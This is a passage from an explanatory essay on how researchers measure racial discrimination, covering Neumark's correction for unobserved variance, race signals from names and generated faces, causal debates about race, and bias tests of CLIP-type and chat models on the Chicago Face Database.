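Marked down by 0.2: γ = 0.8 × (−1.50) − (−1.00) = −0.2

The results are the same for the better résumés. In the last row, the correction recovers the full penalty even though those résumés showed no gap.

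With real data, Neumark does this in a single step using a heteroskedastic probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes in which the spread of the unobserved part can differ between groups. He then splits the estimated effect of race into a level effect, which works through the employer's valuation of the applicant, and an effect that works through the spread. The level effect is the corrected estimate of discrimination. If employers also expect the average of Xᴵᴵ to differ between groups, the level effect includes that form of statistical discrimination, so the correction doesn't separate distaste for a group from lower expectations of it.

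The method needs qualifications that actually change callback rates. In the study of 108 large companies, listing an associate degree made no difference to employers, so the degree would say nothing about the spreads. Most researchers have tried to make all their applicants equally good, which leaves nothing to compare. Neumark's advice is to make some résumés better on purpose. (Nothing in the arithmetic requires a human decision-maker, although whether the model suits an AI system is another matter.)

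### What the correction assumes

The correction depends on β being equal for both groups, meaning that a given qualification adds as much to an employer's view of a Black applicant as of a white one. This could fail, for example, if white applicants went to better schools and an extra year of schooling therefore added more to their productivity. Researchers can deal with this by giving both groups addresses in the same school districts. They can do less about an employer who discriminates only against highly educated Black applicants.

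Suppose the spreads are equal, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and employers treat weaker applicants of both races alike but give Black applicants only three quarters of the credit for a better résumé. White z-scores rise from −1 to 1 as before, while Black z-scores rise from −1 to 0.5. The correction gives a ratio of spreads of 2/1.5, or 1.33, and a γ of −0.33. These estimates imply a wider spread among Black applicants and a penalty on all of them, when the true penalty falls only on the better qualified. Both explanations predict the same callback rates, so no amount of data of this kind could distinguish them.

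Varying several qualifications lets researchers partially test the assumption that only the spreads differ. If it holds, the ratio between a qualification's effects on the two groups should be the same for every qualification. With σ_B at 0.8, a degree, an extra year of experience and an academic honour should each raise a Black applicant's z-score 1.25 times as much as a white applicant's. If the ratio were 1.25 for the degree but 0.5 for the honour, a difference in spread alone could not explain both. Researchers can then estimate the spread using only the qualifications that fit the pattern, and let the effects of the others differ by race.

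The test can miss a difference in β because employers might discount all of a Black applicant's qualifications by the same proportion, which would leave the ratios equal. Neumark thinks this unlikely when a study varies many qualifications. A study with few callbacks may also pass the test because it measures the ratios too imprecisely to show that they differ.

Neumark ran further simulations that broke the assumption by making qualifications up to twice as valuable for white applicants. The correction still found no discrimination when there was none, and when there was some, it got the direction right but the size wrong. However, these simulations set the threshold at the average of the unseen traits, and Neumark says the implications are less clear-cut elsewhere. The method also assumes that the unseen traits follow a specified distribution, such as a bell curve, and that employers call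 every applicant above a threshold. An employer looking for the closest fit to a job would instead reject some applicants for being overqualified.

### What it found in the 2004 résumé data

Neumark could use Bertrand and Mullainathan's data because their résumés came in two pools, one stronger than the other. The stronger résumés mainly helped applicants with white-sounding names. So did most individual qualifications that had a clear effect, including experience, academic honours and having an email address. This may mean that employers give Black applicants less credit for their qualifications. In Neumark's model, the pattern instead points to a wider spread among Black applicants in characteristics the résumés don't show.

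Using 4,784 of the applications, Neumark first estimated an ordinary gap of 3.0 percentage points. The correction then gave these results, depending on whether he included men and whether he controlled for neighbourhood:

- The standard deviation of unseen traits was 1.15 to 1.37 times as large for Black applicants as for white ones.
- The level effect was between −5.4 and −8.6 points.
- The spread effect was between +2.8 and +6.2 points, partly offsetting the level effect.

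The résumés were below the threshold, so a wider spread would have helped Black applicants. On this analysis, the original study understated the discrimination against them. When Neumark used only the qualifications that best fitted his assumption, the level effect was even larger, at −7.7 to −9.0 points.

The level effect is a slope calculated for an average application, and does not predict how much the callback rate would change. Taken literally, a fall of 8.6 points from the white callback rate of 9.65 percent would leave hardly any callbacks. The estimates are also much less precise than those of the ordinary gap, with standard errors of about 4 points compared with 0.6 or 0.7. The smallest, −5.4 points, could be due to chance. So could the difference in spread, since none of the estimated ratios was statistically distinguishable from 1. The partial test did not reject the assumption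 of equal β, though one version came fairly close to rejecting it.

The calculation should use many qualifications, because the two résumé pools alone give an unreliable ratio. Converting their callback rates to z-scores implies a spread more than three times as wide for Black applicants. That ratio comes from dividing by the increase for Black applicants, which was small enough to be chance. Since the true increase might be zero, the division can produce almost any ratio.

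### Ten studies re-examined

Neumark and Rich then looked for studies with suitable data and found ten, including Bertrand and Mullainathan's, among more than 80 field experiments on discrimination done in 23 countries since 2000. Six of the ten were about jobs and four were about rented housing.

The job studies gave 13 estimates, and all of them originally showed discrimination. Only six still did after the correction, and these are in bold. All figures except the ratios are in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. A negative number means fewer callbacks for the named group.

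| Group and country | Ordinary gap | Corrected estimate | Ratio of spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish names, Belgium (callback) | −8.2 | +4.4 (6.8) | 0.49 |
| Turkish names, Belgium (immediate interview) | −5.6 | +7.3 (8.7) | 0.55 |
| **Middle Eastern names, Sweden** | −9.5 | −10.2 (2.4) | 1.03 |
| **Gay men, Cyprus** | −41.0 | −47.6 (2.9) | 1.59 |
| **Lesbians, Cyprus** | −41.1 | −49.9 (1.6) | 2.27 |
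| Malay compared with Chinese, Malaysia | −15.2 | +24.4 (10.8) | 0.11 |
| **Chinese, Canada** | −5.3 | −13.1 (4.6) | 1.46 |
| **Indian, Canada** | −5.6 | −10.1 (4.1) | 1.26 |
| Chinese with English first name, Canada | −6.3 | −2.9 (5.4) | 0.84 |
| Pakistani, Canada | −7.3 | −7.6 (7.8) | 0.97 |
| Greek, Canada | −3.5 | −16.9 (20.8) | 1.54 |
| British, Canada | −3.1 | +3.1 (4.5) | 0.75 |
| **Black-sounding names, United States** | −3.0 | −7.0 (4.0) | 1.26 |

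Neumark and Rich conclude that the evidence of discrimination in hiring is less robust than it seems, though they have no doubt that discrimination occurs in many countries. Counting only six of 13 estimates as holding up makes the evidence look weaker than it is, because the other seven failed for different reasons. The Pakistani estimate hardly changed, but its standard error rose from 0.9 to 7.8 points, so it was no longer statistically significant, even though the data showed no sign that the correction was needed. The Greek estimate became much larger and even less precise. Six of the 13 estimates also come from the one Canadian study and share a comparison group, so they are not independent. However, the American result holds up only under a looser statistical standard than usual.

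The Belgian result is a more serious challenge. The estimated spread among Turkish applicants was about half that among native Belgians, and the difference was clearly statistically significant. With weak résumés, this difference could have produced the whole gap. Risk avoidance by employers would not explain the gap, because cautious employers should have preferred the Turkish applicants, who varied less.

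The Malaysian result is harder to believe because it requires unseen traits to vary about nine times as much among Chinese applicants as among Malays, and turns a large disadvantage for Malays into an even larger advantage. Neumark and Rich add that some of the original study's other findings don't fit a simple account of discrimination either.

In housing, all seven estimates held up after the correction, and most barely changed. For Black applicants to American landlords, the gap in replies was 9.0 points before the correction and 9.2 after. The partial test raised doubts about this estimate, but when Neumark and Rich relaxed the assumption for the qualifications that didn't fit, they still found a gap of 6.7 points. They suggest that landlords can learn most of what matters from a rental inquiry, chiefly whether the applicant can pay, so unseen traits have little effect. Employers have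 to work with the person they hire and must guess at much more.

Neumark and Rich also describe a study of recent American college graduates in which John Nunley and colleagues found a lower interview rate for Black applicants. The correction again suggested that the uncorrected gap was an underestimate, but the corrected figure was too imprecise to rule out chance. None of these American comparisons of Black and white applicants suggests that a difference in spread created the gap.

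## What else changes when a name or a photograph changes?

In Neumark's model, R is the applicant's race, which employers have to infer from a name or sometimes a photograph. They may miss the signal of race, or they may infer other things along with it, such as how much money the applicant's family had.

### What employers could learn from a first name

Fryer and Levitt (2003), in *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, studied the first names of children born in California between 1961 and 2000, more than 16 million births in all. They measured how distinctive a name is with an index:

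Index = 100 × Pr(name | Black) / [Pr(name | Black) + Pr(name | white)]

Pr(name | Black) is the share of Black children who receive the name, and Pr(name | white) is the share of white children who do. A name equally common in both groups scores 50, and one four times as common among Black children as among white children scores 80.

In the 1960s, Black and white parents chose fairly similar names. Their choices diverged over about seven years in the early 1970s, especially in segregated neighbourhoods. There, the typical Black girl's name went from being twice as common among Black children as among white children to more than twenty times as common. Fryer and Levitt think the rise of the Black Power movement explains this best. By the end of the study period, more than 40 percent of Black girls born in California had a name given to none of the roughly 100,000 white girls born there that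 year. Black children made up 403 of the 405 children named DeShawn and six of the 2,328 named Molly.

About a quarter of Black families moved the other way and chose names more like those of white children. A distinctive name therefore began to carry information about what kind of family had chosen it. Single mothers and parents in racially isolated neighbourhoods were more likely to choose one, and among Black people born in the 1980s and 1990s a name was a strong signal of social and economic status, which it had not been before. Fryer and Levitt also found that distinctively Black names go along with family characteristics that may predict productivity, even after accounting for the kind of information a résumé contains. An employer who ignores Lakisha could be reacting to a guess about poverty. (They note that screening applicants this way would be illegal.)

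Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers in their study did so. The gap was about the same across occupations, industries and employer sizes. The two findings are compatible, since employers may not use all the information in a name. The names in the 2004 study also came from births between 1974 and 1979, when the divergence was still recent.

After accounting for family background, Fryer and Levitt found no compelling evidence that a distinctively Black name makes a person's later life worse. This seems to contradict the résumé studies, but they suggest that both results could hold if employers use names only to find out an applicant's race. Those employers would learn the applicant's race at the interview anyway, so a Black applicant with a name that isn't distinctively Black would get the interview but still not the job.

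### How often people read a name as intended

*How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis 2017) found 89 correspondence studies since 1970 that used names to signal race. Only 17.5 percent of them included a pretest of how people read the names. Another 37.5 percent reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or from one other published list.

Gaddis then tested names on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The names came from New York birth records for 1994 to 2012 and included 80 first names chosen to represent Black people and 80 chosen to represent white people. Each of 7,881 respondents saw a set of first names, either alone or with a surname, and typed the race or ethnicity they associated with each one. The table gives the share of answers that matched the race the name was chosen to represent.

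| | Black names | White names |
|---|---|---|
| First name alone | 75.0% | 87.3% |
| With a surname typical of the same race | 82.5% | 92.4% |
| With a surname typical of the other race | 66.5% | 67.9% |
| Names chosen by the least educated mothers | 91.8% | 64.0% |
| Names in the middle half for mothers' education | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| Names chosen by the most educated mothers | 59.5% | 75.7% |

The last three rows combine all the surname versions. The figures for white names in those rows are low partly because some respondents saw white first names paired with Hispanic surnames, and few people read those full names as white.

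DaQuan and Jabari show how names can differ in class but not in race. About 92 percent of the New York children with each name had Black mothers, but only 12.8 percent of the mothers who chose DaQuan had been to college, compared with 56.8 percent of those who chose Jabari. Respondents recognised names like DaQuan as Black far more often than names from better-educated mothers, such as Nia and Malcolm. But they had more trouble recognising white names when those names came from less-educated mothers, as Cheyanne did. A researcher who picks the most recognisable Black and white names will therefore also widen the class difference between them.

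Unclear names cause a different problem, because employers who don't notice the signal can't act on it. If a name affects replies only through the race that employers perceive, then

observed gap = (b − w) × gap caused by perceived race

where b is the share of employers who read the Black names as Black and w is the share who read the white names as Black. Suppose that being perceived as Black costs an applicant 4 percentage points in callbacks, and that nobody misreads the white names. With names that 91.8 percent of employers recognise, the study would find a gap of 3.7 points. With names that 59.5 percent recognise, it would find 2.4 points, although the employers are equally biased.

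Something like this may have happened in three studies of how employers treat degrees from for-profit colleges. The researchers worked at about the same time and in many of the same cities, but reached quite different conclusions about race. One team paired ordinary or typically white first names with typically Black surnames and found no racial discrimination. Gaddis suggests that the choice of names could explain the different conclusions, though the studies also differed in other ways.

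Name studies also leave out most Black people. In the New York records, only 18.9 percent of Black children had a name that more Black than white mothers chose. Counting mothers this way is a stricter test than Fryer and Levitt's index. If there are five white births for every Black one, a name that is four times as common among Black children still belongs to more white children than Black ones. A study that uses only names like Lakisha and Jamal cannot show how employers treat a Black applicant called Michael.

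### Information equivalence

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give a name to the condition that these studies need. Information equivalence means that changing one piece of information about a person or situation does not change what people believe about its other background features. Written for a name study, the condition is

B_i(Z = 1) = B_i(Z = 0) for every employer i

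Z is 1 if the application has a Black-sounding name and 0 if it has a white-sounding one. B_i is everything employer i believes about the applicant apart from race. If B_i changes with Z, the name can affect the reply through those other beliefs, and the callback gap no longer measures the effect of perceived race alone.

Random assignment balances the applications before they go out, but it does not guarantee information equivalence, because employers form the relevant beliefs later, when they read the name.

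Dafoe and colleagues argue that researchers can often predict these beliefs, because people know roughly which things go together in the real world and use this knowledge to fill in what a description leaves out. In one experiment, 3,080 Americans read about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Half learned that it was a democracy and half that it was not. Those who learned that it was a democracy were more likely to think that it was rich, mostly white, mostly Christian and an ally of the United States. If they were less willing to attack it, any of these beliefs could have been the reason.

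Questions like these are placebo tests. Researchers ask about something that the experiment should not affect, and a difference between the groups is a warning that information equivalence has failed. Dafoe and colleagues used them to compare three remedies:

- Asking readers to treat the scenario as abstract made little difference.
- Adding details about the country's alliances, trade and military strength reduced the differences on those points, but large differences remained on religion, race and wealth.
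- Making the type of government depend on chance worked best. In this version, a gunman shoots the president of a fragile democracy. Either the president dies and the army takes over, or the bullet hits the president's shoulder and democracy survives.

They then applied the placebo tests to race, using an earlier experiment by Christopher DeSante in which Americans judged welfare applicants with names such as Emily and Latoya. DeSante had tried to rule out guesses about work ethic by adding an assessment of the applicant as a worker. With the assessment, participants' beliefs about Emily and Latoya became more alike on points such as work experience and criminal convictions. The beliefs still differed on whether the applicant had grown up poor and whether she was likely to have another child soon. Only 156 people saw the basic version and 312 the one with the assessment, so the test could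 have missed other differences.

Like DeSante's assessment, a résumé keeps beliefs constant about the qualifications it lists and perhaps about closely related ones. Dafoe and colleagues could not find an equivalent of the gunman example for race, because it is hard to imagine a chance event that determines someone's race without affecting their background.

Information equivalence can fail in two ways in a name study, and the gap means something different in each. An employer may expect any Black applicant to come from a poorer family, which is statistical discrimination that a Black applicant would face under any name. Or the employer may expect this of a Black applicant called Lakisha but not of one called Emily. Part of the gap is then a penalty for a particular kind of name, and most Black applicants would never face it.

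Sending out applications under the names DaQuan and Jabari would not fully separate the effects of race and class. If Jabari got more callbacks, employers might have taken him for a middle-class Black man, or they might not have realised he was Black.

### A photograph in place of a name

A photograph can signal race when a name, such as Michael, does not. *LinkedOut?* (Evsyukova, Rusche and Mill, 2025) used photographs this way in an experiment on LinkedIn. The experiment used 408 fictitious profiles, eight for each American state and the District of Columbia. All were for young men who had recently graduated in business administration and started their first job. Their first names were among the 50 most common for both Black and white men, and their surnames were about equally likely to belong to either group.

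The profiles came in pairs of twins, one Black and one white, with the same education and work history. The researchers gave the twins different names so that LinkedIn would not detect them, but assigned the names at random and signalled race only through the faces.

To make the faces, the researchers began with 100,000 portraits of people who do not exist, produced by an image generator called StyleGAN2. They took all the portraits of young Black men and a similar number of young white men, and converted each into a vector, a long list of numbers that describes the image. They then averaged the vectors in each group and subtracted one average from the other:

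d = average Black vector − average white vector

Adding d to the vector of a white face gives a Black version of it, and subtracting d from the vector of a Black face gives a white version. The researchers did not have to decide which features make a face look Black. They report that the method changes skin tone and facial features but keeps the expression, hairstyle, clothing and background.

This last point needs checking, because a difference between two averages can include more than race. If the generated Black men smiled less on average than the white ones, d would include that difference too, and adding d would make a face look slightly more serious as well as Black.

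Evsyukova and colleagues tested the pictures on about 500 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker saw 20 portraits and earned money for picking out the computer-generated ones. Ten came from the experiment, six showed real people and four were obvious fakes, with deformed features or strange hats. Workers marked 12 percent of the experiment's white faces and 14 percent of its Black faces as fake, compared with 15 percent of the real photographs and 84 percent of the obvious fakes. Each worker then rated ten of the experiment's faces. They nearly always identified the intended race and gender, and gave Black and white faces similar ratings for traits such as trustworthiness, looks, authenticity and intelligence.

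Mill told The Journalist's Resource that the pictures give "a very un-noisy signal" of race (*Economists studied racial discrimination in LinkedIn job networking. Here's what they found*). By contrast, when Gaddis's survey showed Black first names alone, a quarter of the answers did not identify the names as Black.

### Who accepted the requests

The profiles sent connection requests to 19,584 LinkedIn users, half of them women. Each user received one request from a Black profile and another from a white profile, four weeks apart. The two were never twins, because a user might have noticed that they had the same work history and nearly the same face. For example, Michael Dorsey and Joshua Wiggins were twins, as were James Charles and Tyler Flowers, so one group of users received requests from Joshua and James, and another group from Michael and Tyler. The researchers assigned users to the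 groups at random, so both twins in a pair approached similar people.

Users accepted 23 percent of requests from Black profiles and 26 percent of those from white profiles. By the end, the average Black profile had 23.1 connections and the average white profile had 26.2, about 13 percent more. The gap appeared in the first week and was nearly the same for graduates of higher- and lower-ranked universities.

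As in a paired résumé study, the gap comes entirely from users who treated the two requests differently. Of these, 1,821 accepted only the white profile and 1,223 accepted only the Black one. McNemar's test gives a statistic of about 117 for this split, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The test treats every user's decision as independent, but each profile approached 96 users, and a single appealing face could have led many of them to accept. Comparing twins guards against this. The white twin ended with more connections in 66 percent of pairs, and the Black twin in 29 percent.

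The gap was 4.3 percentage points among women and 1.9 among men, although labour economists the researchers surveyed had expected women to discriminate less. All the profiles were male, so the experiment cannot show whether women would also favour white women over Black women.

Evsyukova and colleagues left out women partly because including them would have doubled the size of the experiment, and partly because people may respond to requests from young women for other reasons, such as sexual interest. The software also made more errors when it changed the race of women's faces, and the image collection contained too few young Black women. Generated faces are therefore easiest to use for groups that the image generator already depicts often and well.

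### What equal ratings prove

The ratings are a kind of placebo test. Raters did not find the Black faces less intelligent or less attractive, either of which could have explained the lower acceptance rate. The gap also remained when the researchers adjusted for each picture's ratings. This makes it unlikely that an obvious flaw in the pictures of Black faces, such as unnatural skin or an unfriendly expression, caused the result.

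Equal ratings are weaker evidence that the faces differ only in race. Ratings cover only the traits researchers ask about, and two faces that look equally intelligent may still suggest different family incomes. The raters were also paid to study the pictures, while a LinkedIn user may only glance at a small one beside a request.

The raters may also be biased. Suppose they mark any Black face down by half a point for trustworthiness. If the software changed only race, the Black faces should get lower ratings. If it also made them look slightly friendlier, the two effects could cancel out and the ratings would be equal. Equal ratings could therefore mean that the pictures are well matched and the raters are fair, or that a flaw in the pictures has offset the raters' bias. Unequal ratings could likewise come from biased raters or from flawed pictures.

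Ratings are more useful for learning what people infer from a face than for showing that two faces match. To check the match, researchers could measure features that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the person, such as smile width or background brightness.

### Swapping the pictures

In the second stage, the profiles asked their new connections for career advice. Simply comparing the replies would have been misleading, because people who had accepted a request from a Black man might be less prejudiced or more helpful than people who had accepted one from a white man. The two networks did differ. Among users who accepted only one request, those who chose the Black profile were older, earned more and had more connections.

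Evsyukova and colleagues dealt with this by swapping the pictures of half the twins. Someone who had accepted a white Michael might now receive a message from the same profile with a Black man's picture. After the swap, Black and white profiles had equivalent networks on average. Users did not seem to notice, since swapped profiles lost no more connections and received no more visits or blocks than the others.

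The profiles sent 3,319 messages, about 21 percent of which got a reply. Black and white profiles received replies at the same rate, and the replies were equally long and useful. The researchers describe this null result as precise. Black profiles would have received less help overall, because they had fewer people to ask.

The null result is also some evidence that the software didn't make the Black faces look odd or untrustworthy, since that might have made people less willing to answer messages from those profiles. This evidence is limited because everyone who got a message had already accepted at least one of the two requests, and answering a message from a connection is a different decision from accepting a stranger. Users may also have paid little attention to the picture once the profile was in their network. Evsyukova and colleagues favour an explanation based on attention, in which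 people spend little effort on a stranger's request and judge it by whatever is easiest to see.

### Can race vary on its own?

The LinkedIn experiment kept a man's hair, clothes and work history the same but changed his apparent race. Some scholars doubt that this isolates the effect of race, however good the pictures are.

American courts often define discrimination by a comparison of this kind. According to a 2019 essay in Phenomenal World, the computer scientist Judea Pearl used a ruling in an employment case, *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, to support a causal definition of discrimination. Under that ruling, the question is whether the employer would have done the same "had the employee been of a different race" and everything else been equal.

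An early objection was that nobody can carry out this change. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that an attribute such as race cannot be a cause in an experiment, because a person whose attribute changed would no longer be the same person. James Greiner and Donald Rubin answered in 2011 that researchers should change the decision-maker's perception of race instead, as audits do when they vary the signal. Researchers can then define the effect as

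E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)]

D is the race the decision-maker perceives, either b for Black or w for white. X is the other features of the case, which stay the same, Y is the decision, and E is the average over all cases. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) give this formula in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*. They report that the perception view now dominates research on the causal effects of race, but they reject that view.

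In 2016, Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed another way around the objection. They describe race as a "bundle of sticks", a collection of parts that includes skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood. Researchers can't change the whole bundle, but they can change some parts and measure the effect of each. Changing a name alters one part, and changing a photograph alters others.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, makes a different objection. The title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how New Yorkers treat a white man. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that make-up, names and photographs can get around the practical problem, but she argues that the comparison rests on a mistaken idea of race. Most scholars say that race is a social category that slavery, segregation and other practices created,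 and that skin colour and names are only signs of it. Researchers who change the signs and call the result "the effect of race" are treating the signs as the category itself.

She also argues that race affects how people interpret everything else about a person. She notes that a hoodie can have fatal consequences because of race. A viewer who sees photographs of a Black man and a white man in the same hoodie may find it threatening on one and ordinary on the other. To that viewer, the men differ in more than race, because the hoodie means something different on each of them.

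The hoodie example alone does not refute the causal approach, because a statistical model can let the effect of a hoodie depend on the wearer's race, just as Neumark lets some qualifications count for more under a white name than under a Black one. An experiment that varied both the hoodie and the face could measure how much the effect of each depends on the other. It is harder to decide which differences in what viewers believe are part of the effect of race and which are confounds.

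Suppose an employer sees a Black applicant and assumes he grew up poor. If this assumption is part of what it means to perceive him as Black, a study that prevents it, for instance by adding details of a wealthy upbringing, removes part of the effect it set out to measure. If the assumption is separate from race, a study that allows it has a confound. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that researchers often avoid choosing between these views. Researchers may say they want to measure the whole effect of perceived race, then hold constant beliefs about income or criminal record that they themselves regard as part of that perception. In doing so, they make a moral judgement that acting on some beliefs is discrimination and acting on others isn't, but they present it as a statistical judgement.

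Kohler-Hausmann therefore thinks that researchers need a theory of what race is and of what fair treatment requires before they can call a difference discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that empirical tests are still possible, as long as researchers state and defend their assumptions about both. The dispute continues, and *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) lists both critics of the causal approach and a defence of it by Weinberger.

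### What a gap between two faces means

Everyone in this dispute can accept that the LinkedIn pictures changed how people responded. They disagree about what to call the difference of 3 percentage points.

Greiner and Rubin define the effect of race as the effect of perceiving a man as Black rather than white. This includes whatever users inferred from his race, such as a guess about his family or his abilities. It should not include the effect of a smile that the software changed by accident, because the smile is not part of how users perceived his race. The result therefore depends on whether users saw the intended race and whether the pictures matched in other respects.

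On Sen and Wasow's view, the gap is the effect of changing skin tone and facial features while keeping other parts of the bundle fixed. A Black face made from a white one still has the white man's haircut and clothes. Users never saw hairstyles that are more common among Black men, so the experiment cannot show how they would have responded. A study that also changed the hair might find a larger gap, and both estimates could be correct because they measure different things. Researchers who edit faces to test vision-language models also choose which parts to change.

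For Kohler-Hausmann, the 3-point gap is a real difference in treatment, but no experiment can show that race alone caused it. Whether the gap is discrimination depends on why it would be wrong to treat the two men differently. It is easy to argue that it was wrong here, since the profiles had equivalent qualifications and users lost little by accepting a request. The argument would be harder to make if viewers had to guess a fact about the person, such as his income, because a guess can reflect real differences between groups without deciding how anyone is treated.

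## Are standardized portraits of different people matched pairs?

Standardized portraits have the same weakness as the Urban Institute's pairs of testers. Even when the shirts and lighting are alike, the pictures show different people, and a man who happens to look friendlier than another will look friendlier every time a researcher shows his picture to a model.

### What the Chicago Face Database holds constant

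*The Chicago face database* (Ma, Correll and Wittenbrink, 2015) introduced a free set of portraits for psychology experiments on topics such as prejudice and first impressions. The researchers recruited people by e-mail through a University of Chicago research laboratory, through referrals from earlier recruits, and by seeking amateur actors who could produce convincing expressions. The first release covered 158 people aged 18 to 40 who described themselves as Black or white: 48 Black women, 37 Black men, 37 white women and 36 white men.

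Everyone wore a grey T-shirt and sat at the same distance from the camera, under the same three lamps and in front of the same white cloth. The photographer moved the camera to each person's eye level. Ma and colleagues chose one picture of each person with a neutral expression. They then used Photoshop to remove earrings, piercings and facial hair, match face size and colour temperature, and put every face on a plain white background.

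These steps remove image confounds that affect models' outputs. Hausladen and colleagues found that smiling affected CLIP's scores, and that lighting affected them about as much as age did.

The portraits come with ratings and measurements. Each of 1,087 raters saw 10 or 15 faces, guessed each person's age, race and gender, and scored each face from 1 to 7 on 13 traits, such as attractive, trustworthy, threatening and happy. Another 45 people placed the faces on a scale from "very white" to "very Black". Research assistants also measured each face, including its brightness, nose width and lip thickness.

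The database later grew to 597 people: 197 Black, 183 white, 109 Asian and 108 Latino. By early 2021, people had downloaded it more than 7,000 times and used its faces in 700 published papers, according to *The India Face Set* (Lakshmi, Wittenbrink and colleagues, 2021).

### What still differs between the racial groups

All this standardizes the photograph but not the person. Some of the remaining differences make a face look Black or white. Ma and colleagues found that brightness, nose shape, lip fullness, chin length and forehead height varied together across the 158 faces. A single score combining these features closely tracked raters' judgments of how Black or white a face looked, with a correlation of 0.93 in magnitude, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

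Because everyone was photographed under the same lighting, a difference in brightness between two of these portraits comes mostly from skin tone. Researchers could match the groups on brightness only by choosing lighter-skinned Black people and darker-skinned white people, which would make race less apparent in the portraits.

Hair differs too, since the volunteers wore the same shirt but kept their own hair. Ma, Koltai and colleagues (2018), in *Race Signaling Features*, found that raters saw white people with lighter hair as more typically white. They measured hair brightness but deliberately left out texture ratings. A rater who notices other typically Black features may see the same hair as kinkier, so the rating would partly reflect the rest of the face. Researchers therefore have no neutral measure for matching faces on hair texture.

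Age and attractiveness look well balanced, at least in the first release. How Black a face looked had a correlation of 0.12 in absolute value with its estimated age and 0.10 with its rated attractiveness, both small enough to be due to chance.

The result for attractiveness is less reassuring than it looks, because Ma and colleagues told raters to judge each face against others of the same race and gender. A rater who follows this instruction gives high scores to the best-looking Black men and to the best-looking white men, even if they think one group is better looking than the other. The two averages then come out about equal whatever the rater thinks of the groups. (Raters estimated age in years, so the age figure doesn't have this problem.)

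The neutral expressions are not identical either. Raters saw more happiness in some neutral faces than in others, and they tended to find the happier-looking faces more attractive.

### A test of CLIP-type models on 597 faces

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) used all 597 neutral portraits to test 14 CLIP-type models from OpenCLIP, a project that publishes open versions of CLIP. Some were trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web and others on 2 billion, so the researchers could examine the effect of a larger training set.

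They scored each face against eight captions of the form "a photo of a criminal". The other seven captions used the words human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief and suspicious person. All but "human being" came from a test that OpenAI had run on the original CLIP. A standard formula then turned the eight scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_j = exp(100 c_j) / Σ_k exp(100 c_k)

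Here c_j is the cosine similarity between the face and caption j. Because of the factor of 100, a caption whose cosine is only 0.05 higher than another's is about 148 times as probable. One caption also always gets the highest probability, even if all eight fit the face badly, so the results depend heavily on which labels the researchers offer.

The table shows how often "criminal" won on the largest design they tested, which has about 428 million parameters.

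| | Trained on 400 million pairs | Trained on 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 12.4% | 77.4% |
| Latino men | 1.9% | 71.2% |
| White men | 8.1% | 61.3% |
| Asian men | 0% | 28.8% |
| Black women | 21.2% | 41.3% |
| Latina women | 3.6% | 39.3% |
| White women | 2.2% | 23.3% |
| Asian women | 0% | 7.0% |

The paper's abstract lists increases of 65 percent for Black men and 69 percent for Latino men, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, the rate for Black men rose more than sixfold.

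With the larger training set, the label also became much more common for white men, so most of the change was a general shift towards "criminal". The gap between Black and white men grew from about 4 points to 16. In both groups, the rise in "criminal" was matched almost entirely by a fall in "suspicious person", while "human being" hardly changed.

On two smaller designs, more training data made the label "criminal" less common but did not always narrow the gap between Black and white men. On one of them, the rate fell from 99 to 80 percent for Black men and from 89 to 33 percent for white men, so the gap grew from 10 points to 46.

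The evidence that larger models respond differently to more data is limited because it comes from a single large model design. Several of the 14 models are also near-duplicates, saved at slightly different points in the same training run. Birhane and colleagues warn that different labels, caption wording or models could reverse the results. Their figures are best read as describing an earlier generation of models.

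A later comparison suggests that the source of the data matters more than the amount. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP on face tests balanced across groups. Larger OpenCLIP models showed more gender and racial bias, and so did those trained on 2 billion image-text pairs instead of 400 million. In OpenAI's CLIP, however, a larger model showed less gender bias. With model size and amount of data held equal, OpenCLIP's public web data produced more racial bias but less gender bias than OpenAI's private collection. A finding that more data makes models more biased may therefore hold only for a particular collection of data.

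### Faces affect models for reasons other than race

In preliminary results, Birhane and colleagues found that "criminal" scores correlated strongly with two measurements in the database, the ratio of a face's width to its height and how far the cheekbones stand out. Neither measurement was closely related to race in the original 158 faces. Wide faces could therefore raise a model's "criminal" scores without creating a racial gap if they are equally common in both groups of pictures, but in a small set they may be more common in one group.

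People also judge character from faces, and models trained on human captions seem to learn these judgments. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (2024) reports that CLIP-type models reproduce human first impressions, most closely for visible qualities on which people agree, such as age and happiness. For most traits, the models trained on 2 billion image-text pairs were closer to human ratings than OpenAI's models were.

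Chat models also judge character from faces. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) reports 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 trials. GPT-4o reliably judged some faces as more competent or trustworthy than others and extended these judgements to related traits. The face also affected whether GPT-4o linked a person to murder or human trafficking, and whom it selected for a job or venture capital funding. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same patterns, usually more strongly.

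In one experiment, GPT-4o judged the faces of primates. Human racial categories don't apply to these animals, so face shape can evidently affect a model's judgement by itself. Lehr and colleagues contrast this with the models' tendency not to endorse stereotypes about race or gender openly. For example, a model may refuse to rank races by trustworthiness but still readily choose the more trustworthy of two faces.

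Attractiveness has a particularly broad effect. In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) applied a popular selfie app's beauty filter to portraits of 462 people, 300 from the Chicago database and 162 from FACES, a set that varies in age but not in race. This gave them 924 images, counting the originals. Human raters found 96.1 percent of the people more attractive after the filter and nobody less attractive.

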